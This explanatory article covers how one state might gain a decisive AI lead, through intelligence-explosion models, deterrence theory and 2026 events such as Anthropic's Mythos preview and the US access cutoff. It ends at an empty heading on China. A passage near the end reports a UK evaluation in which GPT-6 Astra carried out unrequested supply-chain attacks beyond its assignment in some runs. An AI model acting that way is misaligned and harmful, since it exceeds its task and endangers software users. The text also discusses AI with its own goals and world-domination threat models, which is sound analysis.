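# If one state suddenly gains a decisive lead in AI: how it could happen and what its rivals could do

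## What is a discontinuous takeoff led by a state?

A discontinuous takeoff led by a state is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities jump far above their earlier trend, and one government, or firms under its direction, has the resulting systems before anyone else. Writers on AI governance and international relations are interested in it because the leading state might gain the power to dictate terms to all the others, and because the others, expecting this, might take drastic action first.

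In a simple version, two nuclear-armed states have AI of about equal quality. One gathers its best laboratories into a national project, meaning frontier AI development that a state owns, directs or can take over. In spring the project's systems become good enough to do AI research, and the government sets a very large number of copies to work on it. By autumn the project has systems that outclass its best scientists in nearly every field, while the rival still has roughly what both sides had in spring. The government then puts the new systems to work on weapons, cyber operations and industry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same sequence as the default for an American national project, which would automate AI development first and then the other technologies that would bring military superiority. The paper argues against such a plan, partly because advanced AI may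 well have goals of its own, but notes that some decision-makers take the idea seriously.

The AI systems that spring are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. By autumn, the systems are superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. If AI does the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates as a result, the process is usually called an intelligence explosion.

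### Four assumptions in one story

The story needs four things to be true together:

1. Progress jumps: capability rises well above its earlier trend, too fast for rivals to adjust.
2. A state controls the result, through its own project or through authority over firms.
3. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
4. The holder can turn the lead into power over others, including others with nuclear weapons.

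Any of these can fail while the rest hold. For example, a company might build the decisive system and keep it, so that progress has jumped but no state leads. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the distinction between a company and a state matters less than it seems to. Governments can buy capabilities from firms that stay independent, and rivals may treat the firms as an arm of the state anyway. Chinese military researchers, for instance, linked American state power to the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

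A lead can also disappear through diffusion, the spread of a capability to others by publication, copying, theft or independent discovery. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Other analysts expect early leads to compound. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until the rival can no longer catch up.

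Even a large, lasting lead might not make rivals obey. In an essay on the American case for racing, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is only a partial example, since American forces did overthrow its government in 2003. Mateusz also objects that advocates of racing usually argue about whether the United States should race, but assume that AI could in principle let a state dominate others and that the United States could build such AI soon.

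### A jump, a fast climb and a secret

Strictly speaking, a discontinuity is a break in a trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. If a test score has been rising by ten points a year and one new system raises it by fifty, that is a five-year discontinuity. The ratings of chess programs jumped by a little over five years' progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technologies of any kind. AI Impacts had verified about five in an unfinished search. It found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, though it called the question open.

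Progress can be continuous and still very fast. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. An intelligence explosion would probably also be continuous but very fast. AI Impacts notes that each step would come only a little faster than the one before, though from outside the process could look much like a discontinuity.

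Whether AI progress jumps or rises quickly along a smooth curve matters less to a rival government than to a statistician. If a state needs five years to build chip factories or rework its missile forces but is overtaken in one, it gains little from knowing that the progress was smooth. A definition of discontinuous takeoff that is useful for strategy therefore has to include the time rivals need to adjust, as well as the trend.

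Writers use "slow" and "fast" takeoff to mean different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary. In his scheme, according to AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers often call a takeoff of a few years slow. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale uses "slow takeoff" for the months or years he expects a takeoff from today's language models to last, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

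Secrecy can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If the project in the opening story had improved steadily for three years in secret, its rival would see all three years of progress at once on finding out. Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after the first Soviet test, and even then some senior American officials did not believe that their monopoly had ended. An advance in AI will probably leave no such trace in the air. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same programme and disagree about who is ahead. A government may also infer that its rival has made a leap that never happened.

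### When is an advantage decisive?

In the same book, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the leader would hold. Mateusz quotes his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This sets a very high bar for power, but it doesn't specify what losses the leader might suffer in achieving domination or how long the domination must last. Pimpale notes, however, that Bostrom tied the idea to what he called a singleton, a permanent world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

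Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, taken from a forthcoming work by Coates. A state must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They add that reaching this position means reducing the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below "unacceptably disastrous levels". This condition is not part of the definition, but it is hard to see how a state could meet the definition without it.

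On a literal reading of Bostrom's sentence, a state has a decisive strategic advantage even if it could defeat every rival only by losing its own twenty largest cities. On the stricter account it does not, because no sane government would accept that loss and its rivals know this. The stricter account also excludes a state that could dominate everyone for five years, until the others caught up. The choice of definition therefore determines how much someone has to prove. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not yield an advantage that meets the stricter definition.

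The obstacle to a decisive military advantage is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that the near-certainty of such retaliation has held nuclear powers back from large-scale attacks on one another since the late 1950s. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) therefore argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue adversaries by other means, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, while nuclear deterrence stays intact. A "strategic monopoly" also upends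 the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy. Much talk of "winning" the AI race blurs the two, but evidence that a state could achieve subnuclear dominance does little to show that it could achieve a strategic monopoly.

Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the will to do it. Pimpale prefers to count both, and asks whether an actor has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. By that test, a weapon that would kill nearly all of humanity might be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. The test is easier to apply than Bostrom's, though the answer depends on a guess about what leaders would do with power that no leader has ever had.

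### How the state entered the story

The oldest part of the idea dates to 1965 and doesn't involve governments. Pimpale recounts that the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than any human would also be better than humans at designing machines. It would design an even smarter one, and the cycle could continue until people were far behind.

The question of who would own such a machine became prominent in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world because its AI would improve itself. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread by trade and copying, so no project would get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

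*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discusses an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A state that already produces a quarter of world output, however, would only have to triple its output to match everyone else combined. Grace similarly suggested that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the early atomic bomb, while a small group would have found that hard.

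Christiano made the case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, which revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year ($2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$), compared with 100% for doubling in one. His reasoning is that somewhat worse AI comes first and is already very useful. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him as expecting AI strong enough for 50% growth to arrive years before AI strong enough for 100%. A gradual takeoff would give the world warning, and several states would probably be advancing at once. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

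But gradual progress does not rule out a decisive lead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a great power some thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If future progress is ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. The essay concedes that no nation got thirty years ahead, and it remains an open question how likely anyone is to gain the equivalent lead if progress speeds up.

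*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the scenario its present form, in which the United States and China compete for the lead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, and he illustrates the effect with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, in positions it had had ample time to fortify, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had a technological lead of perhaps twenty to thirty years. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence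 explosion.

The Gulf War comparison is good evidence that better technology can beat equal numbers on a battlefield, but much weaker evidence that it would let one state dominate others. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition drove its army out of Kuwait without removing the government in Baghdad. The coalition had also spent years building its equipment and training with it, whereas a state that pulls ahead in AI research begins with designs. Rendall and colleagues report sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would speed up production too, and separately argues that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

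When one state leads another in AI, the behaviour of the state behind becomes part of the problem. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power. Bombing a half-built data centre because of what it might produce in three years would be an example. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, as when a state hits bombers that are already fuelling for a raid. Writers on AI often use the words interchangeably, but an AI lead mostly creates the kind of fear that motivates preventive attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* builds on that fear by proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.

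A rival may fear such an advantage even if it is impossible, because governments act on their own estimates. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary of the United States might reasonably doubt that AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. The adversary might also expect to catch up in time.

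## How could one project pull ahead suddenly?

The usual explanation is that AI takes over AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how this might work. A company trains a system that can do every part of AI research and development (R&D) that people do at a computer. The chips that trained the system can then run many copies of it at once, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading system of early 2025 and millions within a few years. The copies look for better software, which here includes training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which do the next round of research.

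The first such systems may need a lot of computation. If a system takes thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months when people did the research, so the systems would soon need less computation. They guess that the doubling time might drop to a month or two once AI does the research.

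Rendall and colleagues, citing *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), note that AI could also improve the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), each round of AI improving AI takes seconds if AI is redesigning the tools around a model, months if it is improving the long first stage of training, and decades if it is designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. A project that pulls ahead within a year would therefore have to do so mainly through software.

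### When does the loop speed up?

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people and AI systems find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. In theory, an unlimited number of them fits into eight months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

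Ord gives the general version, which comes from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $L$ the amount of research labour. The rate of improvement is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ is above zero, because ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour equals computing power $C$ multiplied by efficiency, so $L = CA$ and the equation becomes

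$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With computing power fixed, growth is exponential if $\lambda = \beta$ and keeps accelerating if $\lambda > \beta$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson reduce this to a single number, $r$, which counts how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If we ignore duplication ($\lambda = 1$), then $r = 1/\beta$ and the condition for an explosion is $r > 1$. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. With $r = 3$, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as the leading systems were improving in 2025 from better software and more chips combined. So even if progress fizzles, systems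 that can already do AI research could still improve very quickly for a year.

### What acceleration does to a three-month lag

Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one is three months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.7.

If successive doublings take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, the leader completes four doublings in 7.5 months and reaches 16 times its starting level. The rival is where the leader was at 4.5 months. It has completed one doubling and a quarter of the next, so it is at $2^{1.25}$, or about 2.4 times the starting level. The leader is ahead by a factor of about 6.7. The same three-month delay now produces a much larger gap, even though the rival has made no mistake.

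The same arithmetic works for other values of $r$:

| Successive doublings (months) | Returns to research ($r$) | Leader's advantage after four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 times |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1.7 times |
| 4, 2.5, 1.6, 1 | 3 | 4.5 times |
| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | No diminishing returns | 6.7 times |

The last row is an extreme case, because in this model doubling times halve only if ideas don't get harder to find at all. With $r = 3$ the gap still grows a lot, while in a fizzle the rival gains on the leader. Ord likewise warns that AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

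A project that is 6.7 times as efficient as its rival can run 6.7 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, but it won't necessarily have 6.7 times the military power. A rival with seven times the chips could run just as many. The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

### How strong are the returns in practice?

The best data on $r$ come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For image recognition, Epoch compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems, though these are less relevant to current AI.

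Eth and Davidson first raise these estimates to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing throughout the period that the data cover and would be fixed in their scenario. The final range includes values both above and below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. The upward adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it can change the conclusion. Without it, halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 would give 0.7, and progress would fizzle. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can fully automate AI research, that hardware stays fixed and that nobody intervenes to stop it.

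The main objection behind the downward adjustment is that AI researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. A million extra researchers may just end up waiting for the same data centre. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Researchers could also work on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

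These replies are plausible, but they don't settle the matter. Eth and Davidson concede that small experiments may be a poor guide to much more capable systems, and that past researchers may have found easy improvements mainly because each new generation of chips let them work at an unexplored scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several other inputs that could run short: data, chips to train new models, chips to run the AI researchers, and human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. How much a shortage matters depends on whether more of another input can make up for it.

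Time is another constraint, since training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that each training run could be shorter than the one before. If the first takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before it, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. However, a project that uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left over to improve its models.

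Ord thinks most models give this constraint too little weight. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a real project goes round the loop one step at a time. He calls the length of a step the generation time, and proves that capability cannot shoot off towards infinity unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. He thinks such a fall is very unlikely. He thinks progress might instead speed up until the loop runs about as fast as machines can run it, continue at that rate, and finally level off.

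This is only mildly reassuring for a rival. If the doubling time in the example above stopped shrinking at half a month, a rival three months behind would end up six doublings behind, a factor of 64. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. A constant tenfold speed-up, for example, would bring a decade of progress every year.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader attack in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues consider perhaps among the strongest critiques available. He argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up everything else, physical resources run short, and intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it.

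The model already includes the first of these points as $\beta$, so the dispute is about its size. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the last one. Chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, as has computing power, but their ratings have risen in roughly a straight line because the rating scale is logarithmic. Whether intelligence grows slowly may therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and resources are harder to answer. They count most heavily against an explosion that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They count less against the lag example, which needs only four or five quick doublings.

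### Jumps without a runaway loop

A project might also find a much better algorithm and run it on chips it already owns. Large improvements seem possible. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$. The brain estimates are very rough, but they suggest that a method as efficient as human learning could get far more out of existing data centres. A rival without the algorithm could not quickly make up the difference by building more data centres.

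The discovery would have to be enormous to count as a jump, though, because algorithms already improve quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a single discovery would have to cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100 to produce a five-year jump in AI Impacts' sense.

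Such jumps are rare, but much larger ones have happened. AI Impacts' later study, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts was searching for jumps and found only ten this large, and the list doesn't show which technology will be next. This is a reason to give a jump a low probability without further evidence, but not to ignore it, since some of the examples were weapons.

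Research could speed up suddenly when AI crosses a capability threshold, even without a great discovery. Suppose AI does 95% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. Research then goes 20 times faster. If AI's share rises to 99%, research goes 100 times faster, and once AI does the last 1%, human speed no longer limits research. Steady progress in automation can therefore make research much faster towards the end. This picture is probably too simple, since chip shortages would limit research well before then. Eth and Davidson also note that human researchers would concentrate on whatever AI could not yet do, so much of the speed-up would arrive before full automation.

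The resulting lead could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish progress in the skills that improve AI from progress in the broader skills that matter to the economy. Ord gives a reason why the first might outpace the second. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and it may stall where no such check exists. A state could then have the world's best AI for writing AI software but get little help from it with strategy or weapons procurement.

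Finally, a company can use its best model internally before anyone outside knows how good it is. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Spending was near zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff got access in late July to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the company had a private head start of several weeks. That isn't much at the current pace, but it would amount to several doublings if AI research ran at the speeds Eth and Davidson consider possible.

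### Progress up to autumn 2026

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the top score rose from about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress became about 90% faster in April 2024, and since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. To jump ahead by ten years of progress at that rate, a new model would have to beat the old record by 140 points, compared with a total gain of about 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

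METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. That looks like acceleration, although METR corrected its method in March and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

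Ord's more basic criticism is that the time horizon resembles the engineer's "mean time between failures", which goes to infinity when a machine stops making mistakes. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but might still be poor at learning new things. A sudden rise in the horizon would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

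Figures on the automation of AI research have changed faster than either measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Code is only part of research, and in a September 2026 post Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to the feedback loop than the share of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

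An outside test found more modest results. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for every 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the task, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The models started from the March 2026 record, when people had already found most of the easy gains, but the easy gains are also mostly gone at the frontier of AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and starts from the common observation that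 the agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. For that, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect of earlier ideas and the help from more capable AI. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over five points, a 9% gain per point makes research about one and a half times as productive, while a 15% gain doubles its productivity.

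By this estimate, the loop is real but too weak to run away. The estimate is shaky because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress up to autumn 2026 therefore looks fast and fairly steady, with an acceleration around 2024. None of these measures shows a jump. They are weaker evidence about what will happen next, since Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show directly whether the loop was getting shorter.

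Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

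## Would a state hold the lead, and how large are national leads now?

Private companies, most of them American, build the strongest AI systems. The United States leads in AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. These companies own their models, so a government that wants the advantage for itself has to get it from a company first.

Soon after chatbots became popular, RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described four possible futures. American companies might stay in charge, with the government buying what they invent. The US government might take over the country's AI computing, algorithms and talent, perhaps together with close allies. Chinese laboratories might make a surprise breakthrough. Or governments and companies might form an international consortium. At the end of 2026 companies were still in charge, but the American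 government had shown that it could cut off access to their models within hours.

### What can a government get from a company?

A state's simplest option is to be a customer. Patell and Guest cite US military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But a customer gets the model on the seller's terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*.

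A government can also decide who else may use a model. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person works in California. A president could go further with emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. That might mean reserving data centres for a military project.

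Joint programmes are another possibility. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The Commission wanted to fund this largely through long contracts with AI and data-centre companies. President Trump also compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy combines federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers to speed up research. This could help the state use AI in science, but it is not a project to build AGI first.

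Nationalisation would give a state the most control, but it would put the lead at considerable risk. A government can seize data centres and model files, but it can't easily make the researchers stay. Pavel and colleagues note that it can't pay competitive salaries for scarce talent, and they warn that a takeover could push other governments to start their own programmes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

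On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge.

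On the day of the accord, Trump also told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The new term therefore covers systems that already exist, and its use in the office's name doesn't mean that the government has AI far better than humans.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of the Force's leaders, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

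The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. One of its purposes is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December White House officials met the companies behind the accord again. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

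These arrangements give officials more information and more influence over the companies. They are well short of a national project, because they don't give the government a frontier model of its own or the authority to decide what the companies train next.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's restricted preview of Claude Mythos, which began on 7 April 2026, is the closest example so far of one country having a dangerous AI capability before any other. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic would give selected companies a preview of the model, its most advanced, instead of releasing it to the public. The company feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic believed AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

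The scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

About 150 more organisations were invited in June.

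Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was choosing partners by how much depended on their software, and the new ones included Indian firms.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from Mythos 5 (the successor to the preview) and Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sold to the general public. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, the Wall Street Journal traced the order to fears that certain prompts could make Fable 5 give out information useful for cyberattacks.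 Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. Because of the order, the Indian companies lost Mythos days after getting it. Financial Express says the US National Security Agency reportedly lost access too, so the US government had temporarily cut off one of its own intelligence agencies from the country's best cyber model.

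The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. It had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted companies and institutions. According to Politico, as cited by The Geek, Anthropic agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate with the government when it releases new models and report malicious activity. Anthropic kept its strongest models restricted afterwards. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

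The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off foreigners' access to a company's AI almost at once. It is much weaker evidence that a government can use that AI however it wants, since the military had failed earlier in the year to get Anthropic to allow the uses it wanted.

### GPT-6 Astra, five months later

Another American company soon had a similar problem. On 1 September 2026, a little under five months after the launch of Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. According to *Path to Astra* and the launch announcement, selected organisations got the model first and paying customers soon after, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

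At least one foreign government tested Astra before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, ran it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on the software supply chain, against targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are better evidence of how readily each model attacks than of the most it could do, and they don't compare American models with Chinese ones.

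Five months is a rough estimate of how long Anthropic was the only company with such capabilities, because the companies used different tests to decide that their models were dangerous, and OpenAI may have had comparable capabilities internally earlier. The estimate also covers only the gap between two American companies. A Chinese company could be much further behind, or could have similar capabilities that it hasn't announced.

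### How far behind is China?

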